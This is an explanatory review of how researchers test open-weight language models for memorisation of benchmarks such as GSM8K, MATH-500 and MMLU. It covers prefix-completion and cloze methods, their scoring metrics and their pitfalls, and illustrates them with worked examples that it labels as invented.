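# Progressive-prefix completion as a test of benchmark memorisation in open-weight language models

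## Benchmark memorisation and how a language model predicts text

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on text from the public web, so test questions or close copies of them can end up in the training data, often with their answers. This is called benchmark contamination, and it can allow a model to correctly answer questions it could not otherwise have solved.

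Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders look for traces of the test items in the model's behaviour. One method is to give the model the opening words of an item, score how well it predicts what comes next, and repeat this with longer openings. Very good prediction of the exact wording suggests memorisation, meaning an ability to reproduce specific training text beyond what general knowledge of the language and subject would allow. The method has no settled name, so this report uses "progressive-prefix completion" for the whole family, which appears in papers as prefix completion, partial-prompt completion, n-gram accuracy and next-token accuracy. The prefix is the opening given to the model, and the remainder is the part left for it to predict.

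### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in work on contamination.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, the collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The researchers behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into their training set and kept 500, chosen at random, for evaluation.
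- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest. The 2025 and 2026 editions have 30 problems each, with single integers as answers, according to *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026).
- MMLU has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).
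- HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Its makers wrote the problems by hand, because their models trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems were already public.

Some of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or MATH-500, where leading models had come close to the maximum. The Indian models in the same comparison have their strongest results on those two tests. Old public tests, which have had the most time to leak into training data, still matter to developers of less capable models.

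### Leaked, memorised, inflated

If a model solves 80% of the competition problems in a benchmark, people expect it to solve about 80% of similar problems that were not in its training data. A correct answer to a problem that leaked into the training data is weak evidence for this, because the model may have recalled the answer.

Training on a benchmark can raise a model's score on it considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were fine-tuned (trained further) on different data. The version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while the version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5%. On AIME 2025, including the benchmarks raised the score from 21.7% to 40.0%. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples without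 the benchmarks produced a higher AIME 2025 score of 60%.

Outsiders cannot retrain a released model without the leaked problems, so they usually test it on new problems of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and found that some models scored up to 8% lower on them, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. The drop measures how inflated a model's original score was, but a model with an inflated score may still be competent. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them. A high score also does not prove a leak. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that Grok-3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 when the problems were new.

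People sometimes use "contaminated" loosely to mean that the benchmark items were in the training data, that the model can reproduce them, or that the model's score is too high. These meanings should be kept separate because experiments have produced each condition without at least one of the others.

Contamination, strictly speaking, is a property of the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any leakage of evaluation data into training data, and distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds looser forms, such as leaks of a paraphrase of the item, its source document, or a web discussion of the benchmark.

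A model can be trained on an item and retain little of it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch with known texts inserted at known points. The finished model had not memorised texts inserted only during the first quarter of training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) added benchmark questions to training data in varying numbers of copies. One model correctly answered 49% of the questions that were not in its training data, 65% of those inserted four times and 96% of those inserted 144 times. But when a smaller model was given the questions early and then trained further on clean text, even the advantage from 144 copies eventually disappeared. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed that models forget leaked items, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after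 a comparable amount of further training, so it is unclear how complete the forgetting is.

A model can also memorise an item without gaining from it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, first made this distinction in a controlled experiment with BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. They trained it on Wikipedia together with labelled test sentences from a sentiment benchmark. They measured memorisation as the difference in accuracy between leaked and unleaked sentences when BERT had to restore the hidden label. They then fine-tuned the model on the actual task and measured the same difference again, calling it exploitation. In one run, memorisation was 15% and exploitation was below 1%.

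Newer work on the MATH test set shows a similar gap. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set. They estimate that a single copy let almost all the models predict the test text better than any amount of clean training would. Accuracy barely changed with up to ten copies, then jumped to its ceiling at around a hundred. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought accuracy back down to the level of an uncontaminated model. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy rise after one copy on three other benchmarks. The format probably explains much of the difference. Those benchmarks ask for a short answer or a choice between options, whereas a MATH solution can run to nearly 2,000 tokens, and a model working from memory has to follow the memorised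 text throughout.

Finally, benchmark scores can rise even when a model hasn't memorised the wording that a completion test looks for. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on reworded equivalents of test problems. This raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by about 20 percentage points, and the gain was as large on problems whose equivalents they had left out of the fine-tuning. They consider memorisation tests, which typically match strings, unlikely to detect this.

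A completion test measures only memorisation, so a low result does not rule out an inflated benchmark score, and a high result does not show how many points the leak added. Memorisation and inflation are loosely related. Across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the probability of generating GSM8K's test text correlated with the drop in score on fresh problems, with a Spearman r² of 0.36.

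### Tokens, probabilities and greedy decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks encoded as whole numbers. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the true preceding text in place. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add:

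log p(remainder | prefix) = log p(token 1 | prefix) + log p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) + …

This sum is the log-probability of the remainder. It is always zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means the model assigned the text a higher probability. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives an average that can be compared across remainders of different lengths. In *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, Dang and Mohaisen (2025) convert this average back into a probability and use it to measure a model's confidence in the true continuation.

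GSM8K contains the sentence "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." In this example, the prefix ends at "friends" and each of the next three words counts as one token. The table gives invented probabilities and their natural logarithms for a model that has not memorised the sentence and one that has.

| Next token | Not memorised | Log | Memorised | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
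| twice | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| a | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| week | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| All three | 0.144 | −1.94 | 0.93 | −0.07 |

Both models easily predict "a week" after "twice", because it is a likely continuation in ordinary English. Their predictions differ clearly only at "twice" itself. The prefix doesn't determine that word, and a reader new to the text could just as easily have guessed "every".

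To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to choose a token at each step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes greedy decoding as always choosing the most probable token. The same prompt therefore gives the same output every time. Suppose the model that has not memorised the sentence gives "every" a probability of 0.50 after "friends". Greedy decoding writes "every", continues from that word and does not produce the true ending, although the model would have predicted two of the ending's three tokens correctly if given the right words before them.

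### Kinds of model

Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on examples of requests and good replies turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that holds a conversation. A distilled model is trained on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. Spiesberger and colleagues used distillation on a small scale when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

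Test items can enter at any of these stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in data used to train Olmo 3 well after pre-training. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. The stage also matters for testing because, as Dang and Mohaisen point out, developers can tune a model to refuse to complete known texts even though it still has them memorised.

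Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and read off the probability it gives to each token, but its training data may still be secret, as with the Qwen3 models. A fully open model comes with its training data. Wei and colleagues place Pythia, OLMo and their own Hubble models in this class, and value them for research on memorisation because everything the models trained on is known. A researcher can therefore check the result of a completion test by looking up whether the test item was in the training data.

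### The prefix-extraction definition of 2022

Completion tests grew out of privacy researchers' concern that models would reveal phone numbers and other personal details from their training data. The tests are based on a definition from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token string *p* directly precedes *s* in the training data and the model, given *p*, produces *s* under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most likely output after "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

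They applied this to the GPT-Neo models and the Pile, the public dataset those models were trained on. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of sequences up to 500 tokens long, and counted a sequence as extractable only if the model wrote all 50 exactly. Some text is easy enough for any model to finish, so they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series, repetitions and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

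Applying the definition requires the training data, which nobody outside the developer has for most open-weight models. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) therefore call a correct continuation a "completion", and use "extraction" only when someone has also shown that the text was in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) have since revised the definition to require that the model give the string a higher probability than it would give comparable text from outside the training data, and that it be nearly certain to produce the string within a realistic number of attempts.

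The 2022 definition gives only a yes-or-no result, so a model that gets 49 of 50 tokens right scores the same as one that gets none. In the Hubble experiments, log-probabilities showed memorisation of Wikipedia passages after four copies, while a yes-or-no measure first detected it at sixteen. Researchers therefore turned to graded scores, such as the share of tokens in the remainder that the model gets right. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used this score early on, and Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) adopted it in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*.

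The test result also depends on how much of the text the model receives. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from the largest GPT-Neo model with a prefix of 50 tokens, and 65% with a prefix of 450. A test at one prefix length can miss memorised text that a longer prefix would reveal, but a longer prefix also makes the rest of the text easier to guess.

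## How the test is run and scored

### The procedure

The tester first chooses which text to use. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the problem statement, so a good completion suggests that the model has memorised the question but doesn't show whether it has memorised the answer. Other researchers add the answer to the end. The paper also omits the chat template, the markers that show an instruction-tuned model where each message begins and ends. The test requires the model to continue the text, but a model tends to reply to text inside a template.

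A program then splits the text into tokens or words. Tokens are convenient for testing a single model, but models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, argue that this makes scores per token incomparable between those models. A long, rare word like "velociraptor" may take several predictions in one model and fewer in another. They instead let the model produce tokens until it reaches the end of a word, then compare the whole word with the true one.

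The text can be revealed one token at a time, which gives a prediction at every position. Wu and colleagues instead cut each problem at 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and had the model write the rest. In one example from MATH-500, the 40% prefix was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

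A "longer prefix" can mean two things. In Wu and colleagues' test, the cut moves forward through the item, so the model receives more text and has less left to predict. In their experiments on GPT-Neo, Carlini and colleagues kept the target fixed and added more of the text that comes before it, which isolates the effect of context. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also keeps the target fixed. It reports that lengthening the prefix from 32 to 64 and 128 tokens made the true continuation more probable in three models, and made the result depend less on any other text placed before the prefix.

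Individual passages can behave differently from the average. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, lengthened prefixes from 10 to 50 tokens in steps of ten. Between 33% and 41% of their passages were most probable with a prefix of intermediate length, so an item's curve may not rise steadily even if the model has memorised it.

Moving the cut later in a benchmark item raises the rate of false alarms, because the items are short and the few remaining words are often easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, calculates that a 60% cut leaves eight words or fewer in 36% of MATH-500 problems, and an 80% cut does so in 73%.

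Finally, the program compares each prediction with the actual text and averages the results. Averaging within each item first gives every item equal weight, whereas pooling all the tokens gives long items more weight. Common words dominate both averages. Dudy and Bedrick point out that a model can reach high accuracy by predicting frequent words well even if it predicts rare ones badly, so they report accuracy separately for frequent, less frequent and rare words. This is useful in a memorisation test because a model is least likely to guess an item's names, numbers and odd turns of phrase.

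### Teacher forcing and free-running completion

After the first prediction, the tester can continue in two ways. Under teacher forcing, the program supplies the true token each time, even if the model predicted a different one, and records the model's prediction for the next token. In free-running completion, the model generates the rest of the text, continuing from its own output. Teacher forcing takes little compute on an open-weight model, because a single pass over the text gives the model's predictions at every position.

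Greedy decoding reproduces the remainder exactly if and only if the true token ranks first at every position under teacher forcing. After the first mistake, the two methods can give very different results, because under greedy decoding the model continues from text that no longer matches the original.

Tiwari and Suh measured how hard it is for a model to recover from a wrong token. They took four-token names from the training data of Llama and OPT, two families of open-weight models, and gave each model the 50 tokens before the name. At each step, they sampled from the five most probable tokens. For 85% to 95% of the names, a version with one or two wrong tokens was no more probable than the exact name. Among the hundred most probable versions with a single wrong token, the error was in the last token in 60 cases for one dataset and 71 for the other, so no later token depended on it.

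In a free-running test, the model continues from its own output, so its score depends partly on where it makes its first mistake. A model that gets the second word wrong may score close to zero even if it could have predicted the other forty. Teacher forcing avoids this by supplying the true text after each prediction, but every true token is also a hint about what follows. A teacher-forced score means little unless the tester knows how well the model does on similar text it has not seen.

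### Scores under teacher forcing

The simplest score is next-token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the true one. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, defines it for a model M, a text T of N tokens and a prefix of length l:

α(M, T, l) = (1 / (N − l)) × Σ 1[M(the l tokens before position i) = token i], for i from l + 1 to N

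The expression in square brackets equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The prefix here is a fixed-length window that slides along the text, so it usually does not start at the beginning.

Nikolić's aim was to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it, on the premise that larger models memorise famous texts better. The experiment used 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and prefixes of 4 to 24 words, with 100 random positions for each text and length. To allow for general skill at prediction, Nikolić also measured accuracy on four recent and obscure texts. Their average is the baseline β(M, l), and the difference is the lift:

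lift = α(M, T, l) − β(M, l)

The baseline β is a rough estimate because it comes from only four texts, so subtracting it can add noise. Nikolić therefore kept both the raw accuracy and the lift. A benchmark test would need a different baseline, preferably new problems in the same style, because an arithmetic word problem is more predictable than obscure prose even when it was not in the model's training data.

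Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, instead count the tokens in the remainder that the model does not rank first when given the true text before them. With k such misses among n tokens, next-token accuracy is 1 − k/n, and k = 0 means that greedy decoding would reproduce the remainder exactly. They tested Pythia-6.9b on 7,000 passages from its training data, with prefixes of over 100 tokens and remainders of ten. Only 10.5% of the passages had k = 0. Another 18.7% had one or two misses, and a test that accepts only perfect completions would have discarded them.

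They also found an average k of around 3 for code and mathematics and around 5 for other text. They suggest that models memorise structured text more readily. But code and mathematics are also easier to predict without memorisation, and k alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Accuracy and k both ignore how close a miss was. A true token with a probability of 0.49 counts as a miss if another has 0.51, and so does a true token with a probability of 0.0001. The probability of the whole remainder keeps this information. Researchers often report it as perplexity:

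perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all the true tokens before it))

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the model becomes less certain.

A remainder can have a very low probability and still be evidence of memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues calculated thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, above which a passage was too probable to be explained by general predictability. In practice, the model would never generate a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷. But over 50 tokens, that probability corresponds to about 0.29 per token, which is high for a text with many possible continuations.

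Conversely, a remainder can be very probable because it is a stock phrase. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". They divide the probability of the remainder after its own prefix by its average probability after unrelated prefixes q₁ to q_c, sampled from the training data:

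ratio = p(remainder | prefix) / ((1/c) × Σ p(remainder | q_j))

A stock phrase is fairly probable after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that would have counted as memorised under earlier definitions failed this criterion. The correction is less useful for the end of a word problem. "How many apples does Tom have left?" is improbable after most prefixes but easy to guess after a story about Tom's apples, so its ratio would be high even in a model that had never seen the problem.

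### Scores for free-running completions

Chen and colleagues compare the model's completion with the true remainder position by position:

share reproduced = (number of positions i at which written token i = true token i) / n

Words are scored by position, so if the model leaves out one word and gets everything else right, every later word is one place out and normally counts as wrong.

*Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts how many consecutive tokens match the original text, starting from the first token after the prefix. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) uses the same count, in words, to check models against a collection of Portuguese web pages. The researchers gave the models the first half of each document and had them write the second half. In over 99% of samples, six words or fewer matched before the first mismatch. A run of twenty matching words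 would therefore be unusual, though a twenty-word threshold may not suit formulaic exam questions.

Wu and colleagues use two scores. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the completion reproduces the remainder word for word and 0 otherwise, after normalisation has removed trivial differences such as spacing. ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

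ROUGE-L = (length of the longest common subsequence) / n

This version measures recall, the share of the true remainder that the completion reproduces. Many programs combine recall with precision, the share of the completion that matches the true remainder.

The two versions agree if both texts have the same length, which Anand's procedure ensures. Anand lets the model write 256 tokens, usually enough to finish the question and begin a solution. An exact match only requires the completion to start with the true remainder. For ROUGE-L, the program first cuts the completion to the remainder's length so that the solution does not affect the score, then flags the item if the score is at least 0.75.

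Completions can score above zero on ROUGE-L without memorisation, because any two English questions share words like "the" and "how many". Given the first 60% of each problem in LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the model, Llama3.1-8B averaged about 0.32 with no exact matches. A ROUGE-L of 0.3 on an old benchmark is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

### Earlier designs

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) ran a completion test on two commercial chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model the opening of a benchmark item with a "guided instruction", which named the dataset and the split (training, validation or test) and told the model to finish the item exactly as it appeared there. They then repeated the request without the names. One item came from WNLI, a benchmark about what pronouns refer to, and began with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. With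 the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote the true ending, "The cat waited at the top." Without the names, it wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning.

Golchin and Surdeanu labelled a whole split as contaminated if naming the dataset significantly improved the average overlap across ten items. Under a second rule, GPT-4 had to judge one completion exact or two nearly exact. This rule agreed with human experts on 92% to 100% of the splits, but the experts had no access to the training data either, so the figure measures agreement about the completions. The method gives one verdict per split, cuts each item at a single point, and needs a model that follows instructions.

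Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, came closer to the progressive form. Their project, BenBench, joins each question to its answer and picks K = 5 starting points spread across the text. At each one, the model receives everything before that point and writes the next n tokens, usually five. N-gram accuracy over S items is the share of these short completions that are entirely correct:

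n-gram accuracy = (1 / (S × K)) × Σ over items Σ over starting points 1[written n tokens = true n tokens]

This method combines the two above. The model generates five tokens from its own output, and then the program returns it to the true text, so a mistake cannot carry past those five tokens. Xu and colleagues also tried ROUGE-L and edit distance in place of an exact match on the five tokens, to allow for benchmark items that developers had reworded before training.

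For a baseline, they had ChatGPT paraphrase each benchmark three times and calculated how far the score fell. In their example, a model scores 38.47% on the original training split and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative fall of 44.06%. They then subtracted the equivalent fall on the test split to cancel out any effect of ChatGPT's style. They acknowledge that a difference near zero can mean either that neither split leaked or that both did.

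Later researchers have reused the score in other fields. *CodeMMLU* (2024) applies it to programming benchmarks. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies it to MMLU and to HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, and reports that models sometimes answered flagged items incorrectly. It therefore separates "weak" leakage, which requires only that an item be flagged, from "strong" leakage, where the model must also answer it correctly.

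### One item, scored in every way

The following item and all the predictions are invented, and each word counts as one token:

"A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 39 of them before noon. How many rolls does the baker have left?"

The item has 25 words, so a cut at 60% leaves ten, starting with "noon". Model A has never seen the item, and Model B has memorised most of it. Under teacher forcing, they make these predictions:

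| True word | A's top word | A's probability for the true word | B's top word | B's probability for the true word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | noon | 0.60 | noon | 0.95 |
| How | How | 0.90 | How | 0.99 |
| many | many | 0.95 | many | 0.99 |
| rolls | rolls | 0.90 | rolls | 0.98 |
| does | are | 0.30 | does | 0.90 |
| the | the | 0.80 | the | 0.98 |
| baker | baker | 0.95 | baker | 0.99 |
| still | have | 0.20 | have | 0.40 |
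| have | have | 0.90 | have | 0.97 |
| left | left | 0.85 | left | 0.97 |

When the models generate freely from the same cut, Model A writes "noon. How many rolls are left? First, find the total", and Model B writes "noon. How many rolls does the baker have left? First". For the lift, suppose both models have a next-token accuracy of 0.70 on new problems of the same kind. For 5-gram accuracy, suppose the starting points come after 5, 10, 15 and 20 words, and Model B completes the 5-gram correctly at the first three points and Model A at none.

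| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lift | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Misses (k) out of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of the remainder | 0.016 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| Share reproduced | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Unbroken run | 4 words | 7 words |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5-gram accuracy | 0 | 0.75 |

Both models score 0 on exact match, Model B because it leaves out "still". Their next-token accuracy is nearly the same, since most of the remainder is easy to guess. But the probabilities they assign to the remainder differ by a factor of almost 19.

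The scores also depend on where the item is cut. At 40%, Model A has to make up the rest of the story and writes "sells each roll for 2 dollars. How much money does the baker make? First, find", which has a ROUGE-L of 0.33. Model B repeats the true text apart from "still" and scores 0.93. At 80%, the prefix ends with "does", and both models write "the baker have left? First". Both score 0.80, which is above Anand's threshold, so the test flags Model A even though it was never trained on the item.

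### Exact match and the length of the remainder

Suppose that a model has a next-token accuracy of 90%, meaning that its top token is right at 90% of positions when it is given the true preceding text, and that its errors fall at random. Its exact-match rate would be about 35% on ten-token remainders (0.9¹⁰) and about 0.5% on fifty-token remainders (0.9⁵⁰).

Reporting only exact matches can make a small improvement in a model's per-token predictions look like a sudden jump in memorisation. At 95% accuracy per token, the exact-match rate over fifty tokens is about 8%, and at 99% it is about 61%.

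This calculation uses how often the true token ranks first, not the probability the model gives it. If the model gives each of the fifty true tokens a probability of 0.9, sampling from the model's distribution will produce all fifty with a probability of about 0.005. Greedy decoding will produce them every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 always ranks first.

### Whether successive hits are independent evidence

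Whether a tester should treat ten correct token predictions in a row as ten separate pieces of evidence depends partly on whether one correct prediction makes the next more likely.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 9,723 medical questions with answers, for up to 100 passes through the data. They gave the model the first 100 characters of each text and counted the matching words that followed. If every word has the same chance p of being right, whatever happened before it, the length of the run follows a geometric distribution:

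P(run of exactly r words) = p^r × (1 − p)

The run lengths came close to this pattern. They also calculated the mutual information between hits, a measure of how much knowing the earlier hits reduces uncertainty about the next one, and found it was low throughout training. They conclude that correctly recalling the first words of a passage does not guarantee that the model will recall the words that follow.

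In Chen and Shokri's results, hits were concentrated in certain passages. The passages averaged 3.9 misses in ten tokens, a hit rate of about 61%. If every token had that same chance of a hit, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of the passages would have had ten hits, but 10.5% did.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues' medical texts were all of one kind, the model had seen each equally often, and the longest run was only 16 words. Chen and Shokri's passages came from seven sources, including encyclopaedia articles, forum posts and code, and the model reproduced over 40% of the code passages perfectly. Hits may be almost independent within a passage while the hit rate varies widely between passages. In that case, early hits are evidence that the passage has a high hit rate, so later hits are more likely. Either memorisation or predictable text could still explain the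 high rate.

Chen and colleagues found that when a model reproduces half of a passage, the correct tokens mostly form one continuous stretch at the start. This pattern could reflect strong dependence between hits, but it could also come from a single mistake that throws off everything after it, because the models were continuing from their own output.

Even if hits are independent, they are not equally informative. The strength of a token's evidence depends on how much more probable the token is for a model that has memorised the item than for one that has not. In the baker example, Model B gives the whole remainder 19 times the probability that Model A does. The words "noon", "does" and "still" account for a factor of 9.5, and the other seven together for a factor of about 2. Both models got those seven right, so most of the hits provide little evidence about memorisation. "Still" is more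 informative than any of the seven, although both models missed it.

Results at different prefix lengths also overlap. If greedy decoding reproduces the rest of an item exactly from a 40% prefix, it will also do so from 60% and 80%, apart from quirks of tokenisation, because the longer prefixes only add text the model had already generated. Exact matches at all three lengths therefore amount to one result.

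Nikolić handles this kind of overlap when comparing two models by averaging the difference in accuracy over all prefix lengths for each text, then applying a statistical test that treats the text as the unit. On a benchmark, the equivalent unit is the item. A test with 20 predictions on each of 500 problems has at most 500 independent observations, and treating them as 10,000 would make chance differences look significant. The number may be even lower if the problems entered the training data in a single file.

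## Single-mask tests and how they compare

Most of the words a model must supply in a progressive-prefix test are easy to guess. In a single-mask test, the tester hides only one word, name or answer option in an otherwise complete text and asks the model to restore it. The model usually sees the text on both sides of the gap and responds to an ordinary prompt, so the tester does not need its token probabilities.

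### The name cloze

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) used a cloze test, in which the model fills a gap in a text, to find out which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. They collected passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one person's name and no other named people, places or organisations, and replaced the name with a blank. In the prompt, they told the model that it had seen the passage in training and had to guess a one-word name. They used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction and scored each book by the share of names the model restored.

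The names are very hard to guess from the passages alone. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the collection, would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers tried the test and got every name wrong. GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first Harry Potter novel, but only about 2% in English-language fiction from outside the US and UK. For books from before 1928, a book's score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from it.

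The researchers could check one result against training data. BERT scored close to zero on almost every book but correctly filled in 13% of the masked names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. They then found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sources.

A model can give the correct name without remembering the sentence. In one passage, a man and his family take seed-yams, hoes and machetes to their farm after heavy rain. The masked name is Okonkwo, the main character of *Things Fall Apart*, and someone who knows the novel could guess it without recalling that sentence.

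### Hidden answer options and question words

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to benchmarks and called it Testset Slot Guessing. One version hides an important word in a question, such as "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?" Many other answers would fit, including "chocolate chip", but a model that has seen the question should favour "fortune" more than a model that hasn't.

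The other version hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and shows the model everything else, including the correct answer. A model that knows the subject could supply a missing correct answer, but a wrong option is only one of many that the question writer could have invented. Deng and colleagues also removed questions whose options are closely related, because a model could infer the missing option from the others. ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden MMLU options exactly, and GPT-4 restored 57%. ChatGPT's rate rose to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the MMLU test set.

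Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, used the option version with two other tests to find uncontaminated models for an experiment. They scored the guesses with ROUGE-L and, at a threshold of 0.4, flagged Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The option version works only on multiple-choice benchmarks, so they could not apply it to GSM8K.

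Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on both versions, using 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For the word version, they hid the longest content word in the question, provided it had at least five letters. For the option version, they counted exact matches and partial matches, in which the guess shared at least half of the option's tokens.

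| Model | Question word, exact | Option, exact | Option, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 15.6% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 19.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 21.4% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 13.1% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 15.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% |
| Average | 47.4% | 14.2% | 45.8% |

On average, a model restored the question word or at least half of the option in 72.5% of the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar give chance baselines of about 0% for exact options, 5% for partial options and 0.002% for question words, and conclude that the models have memorised the vast majority of the questions. But the 0.002% baseline assumes random picks from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The longest word in an exam question is often a technical term, and the rest of the question may make it obvious. The partial score also favours short options,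 since one correct word out of two is enough. The study did not test the models on new questions, which would have shown how often they succeed by guessing.

DeepSeek-R1 restored none of the question words, while every other model restored at least half. A fault in the prompting or in how the program read the model's answers seems a more likely cause than the one Reddy M and Karmakar suggest, which is that the model stores the meaning of the questions without their wording. In another experiment in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the program compared the hidden option with a long piece of reasoning, the two would often share words but never match exactly.

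GPT-4o's 15.6% on exact options is also far below the 57% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. The studies used different models, questions and filters, so it is hard to say why the rates differ, but a rate from one study is a poor baseline for judging results from another.

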